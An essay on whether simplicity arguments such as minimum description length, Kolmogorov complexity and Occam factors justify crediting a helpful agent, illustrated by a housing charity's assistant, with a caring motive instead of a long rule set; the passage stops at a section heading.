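# Simplicity and Compression as Evidence for a Caring Motive over an Exhaustive Rule Set

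## The two explanations of helpful behaviour and how description length compares them

When an agent reliably helps people, at least two kinds of explanation fit its behaviour. It may aim at people's welfare and work out its actions from that aim, or it may follow rules detailed enough to produce the same conduct without any such aim. The aim takes far fewer words to state than the rules, and scientists have long counted simplicity in a theory's favour, a preference known as Ockham's razor. Whether that preference is a good reason to credit a helpful agent with a caring motive is a question for statistics and the philosophy of science as much as for psychology or artificial intelligence.

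Suppose an assistant, which could be a person or a computer program, answers tenants' messages for a housing charity. A mother writes that her boiler has failed and that she has a newborn, and the assistant gives her the emergency repair number before asking for her reference. A man wants to end his lease early, and the assistant explains the notice period and adds how to get his deposit back. Another tenant asks for help with an angry letter, and the assistant writes it and warns him that his landlord could use one sentence against him. After a year the charity has several thousand such exchanges, and in nearly all of them the reply left the tenant better off.

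Under the care hypothesis, this behaviour comes from one objective that tracks the welfare of the people the agent affects, so the repair number and the warning about the letter have the same source. Under the rule-set hypothesis, the behaviour comes from many rules that link situations to actions without referring to welfare as a goal. One rule would put the emergency number first whenever a message mentions both heating and an infant, another would attach the line about deposits to every answer about leases, and others would cover the rest of the year's messages.

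"Care" here means only a motive that tracks welfare, so when the facts about what would help someone change, the agent's actions change too. The agent need not feel anything. The care hypothesis could be true of a person who looks after her clients warmly, a person who does so out of a cool sense of duty, or a program that does so without conscious experience.

AI developers already face a version of this choice. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was moving away from training on a simple list of principles and towards teaching the model why it should act in certain ways. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and includes genuine care among those values. It acknowledges that rules are easier to predict and evaluate, while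 judgment adapts better to new situations. Training may not produce what a developer intends, so the policy doesn't show which hypothesis is true of any particular model.

### Why a finite record fits many hypotheses

The charity's exchanges alone are not enough to decide between the two explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate this kind of problem with a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend moved the hands forward as a joke. All three explanations fit what the watch shows equally well. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the data, but someone who believed all of them equally could not use a watch to tell the time.

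Curve fitting has the same problem. Grünwald (2004) points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that for any n points on a graph, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through them, but with noisy data it typically predicts new points badly.

A table that lists each of the year's messages beside the assistant's reply fits the record perfectly but implies nothing about tomorrow's messages. "Help tenants until the end of the year, then stop" also fits perfectly. Describing goals in finer detail produces still more candidates. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse heading for some cheese wants that piece, any piece, or just relief from hunger. They argue that it is generally very hard to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one added condition. If every message came in English,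 the record would fit an assistant that aims at the welfare of all tenants, of tenants who write in, or of tenants who write in English.

So each hypothesis is a family of candidates with a common form, which Grünwald calls a "model". He calls a single, fully specified member a "point hypothesis". We can compare care with rules by comparing the best member of each family or by averaging over the members of each. Description length uses the first method, and a Bayesian calculation can use either.

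### Two-part codes

In 1978, the statistician Jorma Rissanen began publishing work on minimum description length (MDL), a method for choosing among hypotheses. It rests on the observation that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data. In one of Grünwald's examples, a one-line program prints a string of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001 throughout. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the list of results.

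In its simplest form, MDL picks the hypothesis H that gives the smallest value of

L(H) + L(D given H).

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number of bits needed to write down the data D using that hypothesis. Statisticians call this a two-part code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a message from Alice to Bob, who both already have the inputs, which in the charity's case are the tenants' messages. Alice sends Bob a hypothesis about the assistant, then whatever else he needs to recover every reply exactly.

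The length of that remainder follows from the probabilities that the hypothesis gives to the replies, since L(D given H) = −log₂ P(D given H). A reply with probability 1 under the hypothesis takes no bits to encode, one with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. If a hypothesis gave zero probability to something the assistant wrote, no finite message could encode the record under it. Realistic versions of both hypotheses therefore give some probability to unexpected replies.

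Alice could send an empty hypothesis and then spell out every reply, or send the full table of messages and replies and have nothing left to add. Both messages are about as long as the record itself. Shorter messages come from hypotheses between these extremes. Most of a rule set's description length is in L(H), because every rule takes bits to write. The care hypothesis, "do what is best for the tenant", takes few bits to state, but Bob can't use it to predict replies without an account of what is good for tenants and a planner, which is the part of a model of an agent that turns an objective into actions. A fair comparison includes the bits needed to describe the account and the planner.

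### Kolmogorov complexity

L(H) depends on how cleverly someone writes H down. To remove that dependence, one can take the shortest description there is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter contrast a thousand 9s in a row, which a very short program can print, with a random thousand-digit number, which a program has to contain in full. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) applies the measure to motives: the complexity of a goal is the length of the shortest description of the goal and of the conditions for achieving it.

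K depends on the choice of programming language. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) compares this to the way an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. K is also uncomputable, so no program can take arbitrary data and return the shortest program that prints them. A working description of the assistant's motive therefore gives only an upper bound on the motive's complexity, and someone may later find a shorter description. The same is true of the rules. In practice, the claim that care is shorter than any adequate rule set compares the best descriptions found so far.

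A conditional version, K(x given y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it also receives y as input. The difference matters especially for welfare, because describing what is good for a tenant takes fewer bits when the reader already knows a lot about people.

### From length to probability

None of this yet makes the shorter hypothesis more likely to be true. For that one needs a prior, the probability that a hypothesis has before the data come in. A simplicity prior sets

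P(H) ∝ 2^(−K(H)),

so that each additional bit of description halves the probability. The halving has a mathematical reason. Twice as many strings exist at each length as at the length one bit shorter, so the weight per string has to fall quickly if the total is to stay finite. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the exact condition: for a proper code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all hypotheses is at most one. The weights can then serve as probabilities.

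Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive MDL from this starting point. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after the data:

P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D).

Take the negative logarithm of both sides. P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one that minimises −log P(D given H) − log P(H). Under the simplicity prior, −log P(H) equals K(H) plus a constant that all hypotheses share, and the quantity to minimise is the length of the two-part code again. Write B(H) for that total, K(H) + L(D given H). For the care hypothesis C and the rule-set hypothesis R, the shared terms cancel and leave

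P(C given D) / P(R given D) = 2^(B(R) − B(C)).

Each bit by which the total for care is smaller than the total for the rules doubles the odds in favour of care. A ten-bit advantage makes the odds about a thousand to one, and a twenty-bit advantage makes them about a million to one. The argument looks so powerful to people who accept its premises because ten bits is little more than one typed character. If both hypotheses give every recorded reply the same probability, the data terms also cancel and the odds depend only on K.

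The formula compares only these two hypotheses. Care could be favoured over the rules by a thousand to one and still be improbable if some other explanation of the assistant's conduct were shorter than both. Vitányi and Li equate MDL with Bayesian reasoning only when, roughly, the data look random relative to the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis misses no pattern in them. If an assistant's mistakes all fell on Fridays, any hypothesis that treated them as chance would fail this condition.

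Bayesian reasoning also penalises flexible hypotheses, even without a prior that favours short ones. A family of hypotheses is scored by the average probability that its members gave to the record. A flexible family spreads its probability over many records that might have occurred, so it can place only a little on the one that did. Statisticians call the resulting penalty the Occam factor. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) gives an example in which four measurements of a falling object favour a quadratic law over a cubic one by a factor of about 120, even though the cubic law can match any curve that the quadratic can. The penalty depends on what one knew beforehand about the cubic term. If background knowledge already confined that term to values near zero, the data favour neither law. By the same reasoning, a family of rule sets that allowed any reply to any message would incur a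 heavy penalty, while a family confined to rules that a sensible charity might write would incur a much lighter one.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) is the closest formal precedent for comparing care with rules. It describes a system either as a "device", by its mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", by the function it optimises, and uses Bayes's rule to weigh the two descriptions on behaviour alone. In the most general version of the theory, each device description gets a weight of 2^(−length).

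Their experiments were simpler, with a triangle moving around a small grid that contained four coloured balloons. An agent description named one balloon as the goal. A device description was a table with an action for each of 24 combinations of the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it. There are more than 10^14 possible tables. The calculation favoured the agent description by about 940 to one when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and the device description by hundreds of millions to one when it ran in circles for 25 steps. The calculation averaged over the possible tables, so the penalty on devices was an Occam factor.

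These results show that the method can favour either explanation, but they apply only partly to the charity's assistant. Specifying one of four balloons takes two bits, and specifying a tenant's welfare would surely take more. The agent descriptions also excluded the planner, so calculating the best route to a balloon added nothing to their length. Orseau and colleagues warn that, under one variant of their prior, this exclusion could make everything look like an agent, and they suggest counting the length of the goal twice to compensate.

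### Three questions to keep apart

When people use simplicity as evidence of an agent's motive, they tend to treat three questions as one: which description is shorter, which hypothesis is more probable, and which mechanism the agent contains.

Once the language and the record are fixed, description length is a mathematical fact, even if nobody can compute it exactly. Getting from length to probability requires a further premise, and theorists of description length disagree about whether to supply it. Grünwald denies that MDL assumes simple models are more likely to be true. He calls it a strategy for learning from small samples, one that can be clever even when the process behind the data is extremely complex. In *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical chapter on the best-known theory built around a prior that favours simplicity, Sterkenburg (2026) observes that description lengths and probability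 distributions correspond to each other. A hypothesis is therefore simple relative to a code, just as it is probable relative to a distribution. If he is right, adopting the prior 2^(−K) is a substantive assumption, and the doubling of the odds with each bit follows from it. The Occam factor does not require a preference for short hypotheses, but it still depends on how each family's probability was distributed beforehand.

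The shortest description of an agent's behaviour may not match what the agent contains. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, includes a policy network that can play at a high level without searching through future moves. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description of this network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" takes a few words. The shorter description mentions a goal, even though the network is entirely reactive. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a related worry about defining agents as systems whose behaviour compresses well relative to an objective. Under that definition, a rock that happens to block a flow of water might qualify. The paper proposes asking whether the system would have behaved differently if its actions had had different consequences. For the charity, that might mean moving the emergency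 line to a number that nobody answers at night, letting the assistant find out, and seeing what it tells the next tenant with a broken boiler.

Examining the agent's internal states may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard contend that researchers who look for goals there face the same difficulty as those who study behaviour, because both must decide how finely to specify the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, only a measure of how well a formal model fits the system. Most of the argument about care does not require so strong a conclusion. One can doubt that there is an exact answer to which goal a system has and still think that an assistant with a rule for boilers differs internally from one that works out what a cold household needs.

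### Training and inductive bias

In an artificial neural network, training produces the mechanism. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which usually start out random. Training runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, using a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good replies to tenants.

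Engineers choose the training examples and the training procedure, but they do not write a motive or a list of rules into the weights. Many settings of the weights would fit the examples. Which one the procedure reaches depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on some of these solutions rather than others. Every learning method needs such a bias, as Sterkenburg explains, and any bias that helps in some circumstances will fail in others.

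Training may have an inductive bias towards short solutions. If it does, an observer of a trained network has a causal reason to expect one, whereas an observer who favours short hypotheses about a stranger is relying on an assumption. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for such a bias. It treats training as a search for the shortest two-part code, and in tests on images of handwritten digits its theory predicted well how much data networks needed before they switched from one kind of cue to another. However, the paper counts a solution as simple if the network learns it from few examples, and a motive that is short to state in English may not be easy to learn in this sense. Yang and colleagues add that two predictors can agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere, and that the shorter of them may be a shortcut.

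Description length also depends on earlier training. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network's weights already hold part of the description of a complex solution, so fine-tuning has less to add. A language model that the charity fine-tunes might already have learned a general notion of what is good for people from its training text, but it might equally have learned many customer-service rules.

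## The case that a caring motive is the better-supported explanation

A finite record cannot prove a motive, so defenders of the care hypothesis argue for something weaker. They hold that the agent's conduct so far supports care better than it supports the rules. At full strength, the argument has six steps:

1. Across many varied situations, the agent's actions have nearly always served the people they affected.
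2. An objective that tracks those people's welfare, together with a planner and a list of exceptions, describes the actions in fewer bits than any adequate rule set.
3. When two hypotheses describe the same record, the one with the smaller total length deserves more confidence.
4. The care hypothesis also predicts what the agent does in situations that nobody had considered, where a rule set needs a new rule.
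5. No third explanation does better on the same record.
6. The care hypothesis is therefore the better-supported explanation.

Premise 1 rests on observation, and the variety of the observations matters as much as their number. If ten thousand tenants all asked for the repair number, the record would be long, but a single rule could describe it. Premise 5 is necessary because the odds formula compares only two hypotheses at a time. Orseau and colleagues restricted their calculation in the same way, assuming that every path through the grid came from either an agent or a device. A rival simple motive, such as a wish for approval, would make premise 5 false, and the other steps do not rule one out.

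Premise 3 relies on a preference for short hypotheses, which people can hold more or less strongly. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) includes a way of weighting goals that gives each a prior weight of 2^(−λl), where l is the length of the goal's description and λ is a constant. If λ is 1, this is the simplicity prior, and a twenty-bit advantage amounts to odds of about a million to one. If λ is 0.1, the same advantage amounts to odds of only four to one. People who use different positive values of λ therefore agree about which goal simplicity favours, but can disagree widely about how much that should count.

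### Why an objective can be shorter than the behaviour it produces

Most of the support for premise 2 comes from research on inferring goals from conduct. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation. A program then learns a policy, which specifies an action for every situation, to collect as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell instead started from optimal behaviour and tried to recover the reward function behind it. They suggested that the method might reveal what a natural system is optimising. Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) quotes their reason for seeking the reward function, that it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

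Ng and Russell needed a preference for simplicity from the start, because many reward functions fit any given policy. In Alexander's example, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell looked for a reward that made the observed action clearly better than the next best one, and they penalised large rewards, which pushed most of the values to zero. One of the rewards they used was positive in only one state.

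*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) tested its method against something like rules. An expert program moved in four directions around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The grid was divided into 64 square regions, about one in ten of which carried a reward. A full table of the expert's policy would need an action for each of the 16,384 cells, or 32,768 bits at two bits per action, while the reward can be described with 64 numbers, most of them zero.

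One competing method memorised the expert's action in each cell it had seen the expert visit, and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned a single rule for each region, based on the expert's most frequent actions there. The method that learned a reward came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than the others needed. The regional rules beat the memorised table at first, but they never reached the expert's level, because one rule per region could not express what the expert did. Abbeel and Ng also proved that the number of demonstrations that suffices depends on the number of features in the reward, not on the number of cells in the grid.

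This result is good evidence about what happens when an agent has a compact objective, but much weaker evidence that agents usually have one, because Abbeel and Ng built the expert to maximise a reward of exactly the form their method could express. They also gave the method a planner and a full description of how moves work. Their guarantee covers only performance, so the method may perform as well as the expert without recovering the expert's actual reward.

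Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write that a reward function is usually much more succinct than a policy, especially in tasks that require planning. This general claim has less support than its repetition suggests. They cite Abbeel and Ng, who call it a presupposition on which the field of reinforcement learning rests, though Abbeel and Ng also give examples from outside the field. For instance, researchers in biomechanics have explained primates' limb movements by a single principle, that the limb minimises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

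Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis also limits what premise 2 can mean. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy, and this takes only a short extra program. The shortest description of the policy therefore cannot be much longer than the shortest description of the planner and reward together. An objective can still be much shorter than a table of the behaviour. But if a caring motive and its planner are much shorter than the rules, this is only because the rules are written in a particular form, such as a list that a person could read.

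Compactness does not favour a kind motive over an unkind one either. In a second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of several styles, and the method learned a set of weights for each. Collisions had a negative weight in the "nice" style and a positive weight in the "nasty" style, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. Both objectives used the same features and were about equally short, so the reason to prefer the kind one has to come from the record.

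### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. Suppose that ten yes/no facts describe every message the charity's assistant receives, such as whether there is an infant in the home, whether the heating works, and whether the tenant owes rent. Ten facts give 2^10 = 1,024 possible situations. In each, the assistant takes one of four actions, such as giving the emergency number or passing the message to a member of staff. Specifying one of four actions takes two bits, so a table listing the action for every situation needs 2,048 bits.

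Suppose also that the welfare objective takes 150 bits to write down and the planner 200, and that together they predict the wrong action in 5% of situations. Alice, who is sending the record to Bob, has to mark those exceptions and say which of the other three actions the assistant took. The average cost per situation is

h = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.05 log₂ 3 ≈ 0.37 bits.

The first two terms are the bits needed to mark the exceptions, and the third is the bits needed to specify the actions. Over 1,024 situations, the three terms total about 374 bits. The care hypothesis therefore takes about 724 bits in all, roughly a third of the length of the table.

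With only a few cases, care has no such advantage. After n different situations, memorising the assistant's actions costs 2n bits, while care costs 350 + hn. The two are equal when

n = 350 / (2 − h) ≈ 214.

For fewer than 214 cases, a memorised list is a shorter description than a caring motive. An observer who had seen the assistant do a hundred different helpful things would therefore have no reason, based on length alone, to credit it with care. In general, the two descriptions are equally long when the number of cases equals the bits needed to state the hypothesis divided by the bits it saves per case. Marty and colleagues used the same arithmetic to predict when neural networks would switch cues.

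A table is a weak alternative to compare with care, however, because a single rule can cover many situations. The rule "if there is an infant, the heating is off and it is winter, give the emergency number" ignores the other seven facts, so it fits 128 situations. Writing it takes 18 bits: 3 for the number of conditions, about 13 for the three facts and their values, and 2 for the action. Suppose that 40 rules of this size reproduce all 1,024 actions without error, with the first rule that fits a message deciding the reply. The list takes 720 bits, about the same as care. Under the simplicity prior, the remaining difference of about four bits would favour the rules by some twenty to one, but the figures are too rough to take those odds literally.

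| Different situations observed | Memorised cases (bits) | Care with exceptions (bits) | List of 40 rules (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 387 | 720 |
| 214 | 428 | 428 | 720 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 533 | 720 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 724 | 720 |

A rule takes 18 bits to state and saves two bits each time it replaces a memorised case, so it makes up for its own length after nine cases. If the 40 rules share the situations evenly, they become shorter than memorising at about 360 cases. The caring motive then has the shortest description from 214 cases to about 1,012. Beyond that, the rules are shorter because they make no errors, while the caring motive keeps needing extra bits to account for its errors.

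The result is more sensitive to the planner's error rate than to the length of the objective. If the planner were wrong in 10% of situations, care would need about 993 bits, clearly more than the rules. At 1% it would need about 449, clearly fewer than the rules. The figure of 150 bits for welfare is also open to doubt. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a driver may really be maximising "personal happiness", which is easy to state in English but hard to write as a function of the situations a driver meets.

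Whether 40 rules are enough depends on how the facts combine. If the reply should always give the emergency number when there is an infant in a cold home, one rule covers many situations. If the best reply depends on weighing the infant against the rent arrears, the tenant's health and the time of day, few situations can share a rule and the list grows towards the full table. The objective and planner need not grow. The caring explanation should therefore have the greatest advantage in length where helping people requires weighing many things at once, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's remark about planning.

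### Prediction and accommodation

Real messages will not be limited to ten facts. Suppose a deaf tenant writes that the repair line only takes phone calls, and the assistant arranges the visit for her in writing. Nobody at the charity had thought of this case. An observer who believed the assistant cared about tenants could have predicted this kind of reply, while one who believed it followed rules could add a rule about deaf tenants afterwards.

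Philosophers call it accommodation when someone shapes a hypothesis to fit a fact already known. Suppose the care hypothesis gives its predicted action a probability of 95%, while the rule set has no rule for the case and so treats four possible actions as equally likely. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of care by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, and ten successes multiply them by more than 600,000. Each failure divides the odds by 0.75/0.05, or 15, which cancels about two successes. This calculation does not require a prior that favours short hypotheses.

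Adding a rule after each surprise takes many bits. In the example, a rule about deaf tenants takes 18 bits to explain a reply that Alice could have sent in two. The rule saves bits overall only if more deaf tenants write in and get the same treatment.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether prediction has special value. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory cannot predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress the ignorant (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). Patrick Maher defended prediction in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). In his best-known example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another announces the same 100 results before the first toss and is right about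 the first 99. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher's explanation is that she probably has a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99.

Marc Lange altered the example so that the 99 results alternated between tails and heads. The two forecasts then seem equally good, even though one person still predicted the results and the other accommodated them. Lange concluded that what matters is whether the hypothesis is an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which evidence for one does not support the others.

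The rules in a long list are mostly independent of one another. Learning that the assistant has a rule about boilers therefore gives an observer little evidence of how it handles leases. Under the care hypothesis, the same objective produces both replies, so the assistant's reply about a boiler is also evidence of how it will handle leases, and even of how it will respond to deaf tenants who have not yet written. This seems to be the best reason to give weight to success in unforeseen cases, and it doesn't depend on which hypothesis was written down first.

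John Worrall's account of the wave theory of light makes the point more precise. Physicists can use the pattern of light and dark bands from a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The bands then support the wave theory with that wavelength filled in, but only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, when an observer uses the assistant's replies to fill in a rule, those replies support that particular rule only on the condition that the assistant follows rules at all. The same limit applies to the care hypothesis, because an observer may need some replies to work out how much weight the assistant gives to a tenant's money or health. Only the remaining replies test that hypothesis.

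Defenders of care can abuse this freedom too. Karl Popper complained that Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis were so pliable that they could explain anything. If the assistant writes an angry letter for a tenant, someone may call that care, and if it refuses, the same person may say it refused for the tenant's own good. The care hypothesis predicts something only when an observer settles what counts as good for tenants before reading the replies. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that when a hypothesis is built to fit data already collected, there is less reason to suspect that someone manipulated or fabricated the data to suit it. A charity testing a prediction about care would therefore do well to have people who don't know the prediction judge the replies.

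The evidence from successful prediction also overlaps with the evidence from description length. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already seen, is a fault only when it leads the theory to overfit by matching accidents in the data as well as the pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny proposes a theory after seeing part of it and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before proposing hers. If an outsider can see both theories and score them for fit and simplicity, it no longer matters who predicted what. Penny's success is useful evidence when the outsider can't score them.

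By the same reasoning, premises 2 and 4 should not count as separate evidence. In the worked example, the caring-motive hypothesis already gets credit for every reply it predicts correctly, because it doesn't have to list that reply as an exception. But nobody can calculate the true length of a real assistant's motive or of its best rule set, so success on new cases is a valuable sign that the hypothesis has not overfitted the old ones.

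### Unification and predictive accuracy

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober offered a different defence of simplicity in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). It concerns how well a theory will predict, and it does not require anyone to believe that simple theories are more likely to be true. It uses a 1973 result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which scores a model, in the sense of a family of hypotheses with adjustable parameters, as

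log P(data given the best-fitting member) − k,

where the logarithm is natural and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Subtracting k corrects for the overfitting that extra parameters allow, and under Akaike's assumptions the result is an unbiased estimate of how accurately the model will predict new data. According to *Simplicity in Model Selection*, the paper came as a revelation to philosophers of science, who had tended to treat simplicity as an obscure metaphysical idea.

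Forster and Sober apply the result to unification. A unified theory uses the same parameters for several kinds of data, so it has fewer to adjust. Under the care hypothesis, the weight the assistant gives to a tenant's health affects its replies about boilers, damp and broken lifts, so an observer can estimate that weight from all of them together. If the assistant follows separate rules instead, the observer has to estimate each one from fewer cases. This supports premise 3 for anyone who rejects the simplicity prior, but only with the more modest conclusion that the care hypothesis will better predict what the assistant does next.

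The penalty is also much smaller than in the worked example. Each parameter adds one natural-log unit, or about 1.44 bits, whereas each rule added 18 bits. Suppose the list has 40 adjustable entries, one action per rule, and the care hypothesis has five adjustable weights. The care hypothesis can then fit worse by up to 35 × 1.44, or about 50 bits, before it loses its advantage, and an error rate of 5% uses up that margin after about 138 cases. This calculation favors the rules, because it ignores the freedom to choose their conditions to suit the data. Still, a care hypothesis that is often wrong will lose despite having fewer parameters.

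### Rules that were complete from the start

A defender of rules may say that the complaint about added rules confuses the assistant's rules with its observers' list of them. The charity's staff may have written a complete set before the first message arrived and never changed it. The assistant would then have had a rule for the deaf tenant all along, and the observers would have added it only to their own list.

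The defender is right that it doesn't matter when the rules were written. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", and thought a hypothesis should be judged by the prior reason for it together with the instances that fit it. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. If someone can produce the 40 rules and show that they yield every reply, the rules deserve full credit. Their length still counts against them, because a rule takes as many bits in a finished list as it does when someone adds it later, and in the worked example that leaves a tie.

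The claim that the assistant follows some complete set of rules that nobody can specify is much weaker. The worked example has 4^1,024 possible tables. After 500 situations, 4^524 of them still fit the record, and they divide equally among the four possible actions for the next situation. An observer who weighted them equally would predict the next reply no better than someone who thought the table had a gap there. Favouring short lists of rules over arbitrary tables would improve the forecast, since a short list treats many situations alike, but the observer would then be relying on simplicity too.

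A rule set is also complete only relative to some list of facts. With twenty yes/no facts instead of ten, there are more than a million situations, and a full table takes about 2.1 million bits. A compressed list may grow much more slowly, and a default rule can cover situations its writers didn't foresee. The default "Otherwise, pass the message to a member of staff" takes few bits to state, but it predicts that the assistant will pass the deaf tenant's message to staff. The reply she actually received is the one predicted by "Otherwise, do whatever would help the tenant most." That default refers to welfare as a goal, so a list that includes it no longer belongs to the rule-set hypothesis.

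The reply is harder to answer if the people who wrote the rules cared about tenants. The shortest description of their list might then be "the rules that someone who wanted the best for tenants would write", which could be about as short as the care hypothesis even if the assistant only looked up its answers. The recorded behaviour might fit both accounts equally well. The accounts would predict different behaviour if the emergency line moved to a number that nobody answers at night, provided that the staff had not foreseen the change. Once the assistant knew about the change, it would keep giving out the emergency number at night if it followed the staff's rule, but would look for other help if it worked from the tenant's welfare.

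## The objection that simplicity alone cannot identify a motive

In the worked example, the figures of 18 bits for a rule and 150 for the welfare objective depend on the language used to write them down. Another language would give different totals and might change which explanation is shorter. Critics of the simplicity argument also raise an objection that would stand even if everyone agreed on a language. The same conduct can come from many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it, and some of the shortest combinations are absurd.

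### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Defenders usually answer the worry about language with the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers U and V, which here stand for two programming languages, and any object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c(U,V),

where c(U,V) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate V. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves this by building a program. Take the shortest program that prints x on V, and put the imitation program in front of it. U then behaves like V, runs the rest and prints x. U may also have a shorter program for x, so the sum is only an upper limit. Swapping U and V gives a limit in the other direction, and neither constant depends on x.

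Comparing two motives involves two complexities, so switching languages can change care's lead over the rules by as much as c(U,V) + c(V,U). In the worked example, that lead was 187 bits after 500 situations. An interpreter for one everyday programming language, written in another, takes many thousands of bits. The theorem therefore allows the shorter hypothesis in one ordinary language to be the longer one in another. It doesn't show that this happens, and two similar languages may give nearly the same lengths.

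Sterkenburg warns that the phrase "up to a constant" hides a difference between two situations. In the first, two languages are fixed before the record grows, and the complexities they assign per symbol converge. In the second, the languages are chosen after the record is fixed, and the two complexities can differ by any amount. A charity with a year of messages on file is in the second situation because its record is already fixed.

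### A language in which the rules are shorter

Müller shows how easy it is to build an awkward language. Let s be the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal computer, the shortest program for s will almost certainly be about a million bits long. A second computer could be built to print s when its program is the single digit 0. When a program begins with 1, it drops that digit and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. It can still run every program, so it is universal, but on it s has a complexity of one bit.

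The same trick works for the charity. Suppose the program 0 prints the 40 rules, and a 1 followed by any old program runs that program as before. The rules now take one bit instead of 720, while the caring objective and its planner take 351 instead of 350. After 500 situations, care also needs 183 bits for its exceptions, for a total of 534. The rules are now 533 bits shorter than care, whereas care was 187 bits shorter before the change. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could just as well give the short code to the account of an agent that people find sensible, which here would be care.

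New evidence can overcome such a head start, but the amount required depends on the language. Suppose that messages arrive that the rules don't cover, and that care predicts 95% of the replies. At the earlier odds for each success and failure, each message favours care by about 1.6 bits on average. Care would catch up after roughly 330 such messages, or after more than 600,000 in a language that gave the rules a head start of a million bits. If every message fitted the original ten facts, care would never catch up, because the 40 rules make no errors there.

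Most people will feel that using this language is cheating, but it is hard to explain why in terms of length. An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows the difficulty. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, he defines "grue" as a word that applies to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though they imply different colors for the next emerald.

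Goodman argues that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a speaker starts with. For someone who starts with "green" and "blue", "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions a time. But let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time.

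One can do this with motives too. Say that an assistant "grelps" a tenant if it helps him until the end of the year and ignores him afterwards, and "blignores" him if it does the reverse. In English, "always help" is shorter than "help until the end of the year, then ignore". In the new vocabulary, the second policy is just "always grelp", while steady helpfulness becomes "grelp until the end of the year, then blignore". Goodman did not doubt that emeralds will stay green, but he concluded that one cannot tell from the form of a hypothesis whether its past successes support its predictions. The charity likewise has good reason to expect help in January, but that reason includes a judgment about which words describe real similarities between the assistant's replies.

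### Whether more data removes the dependence

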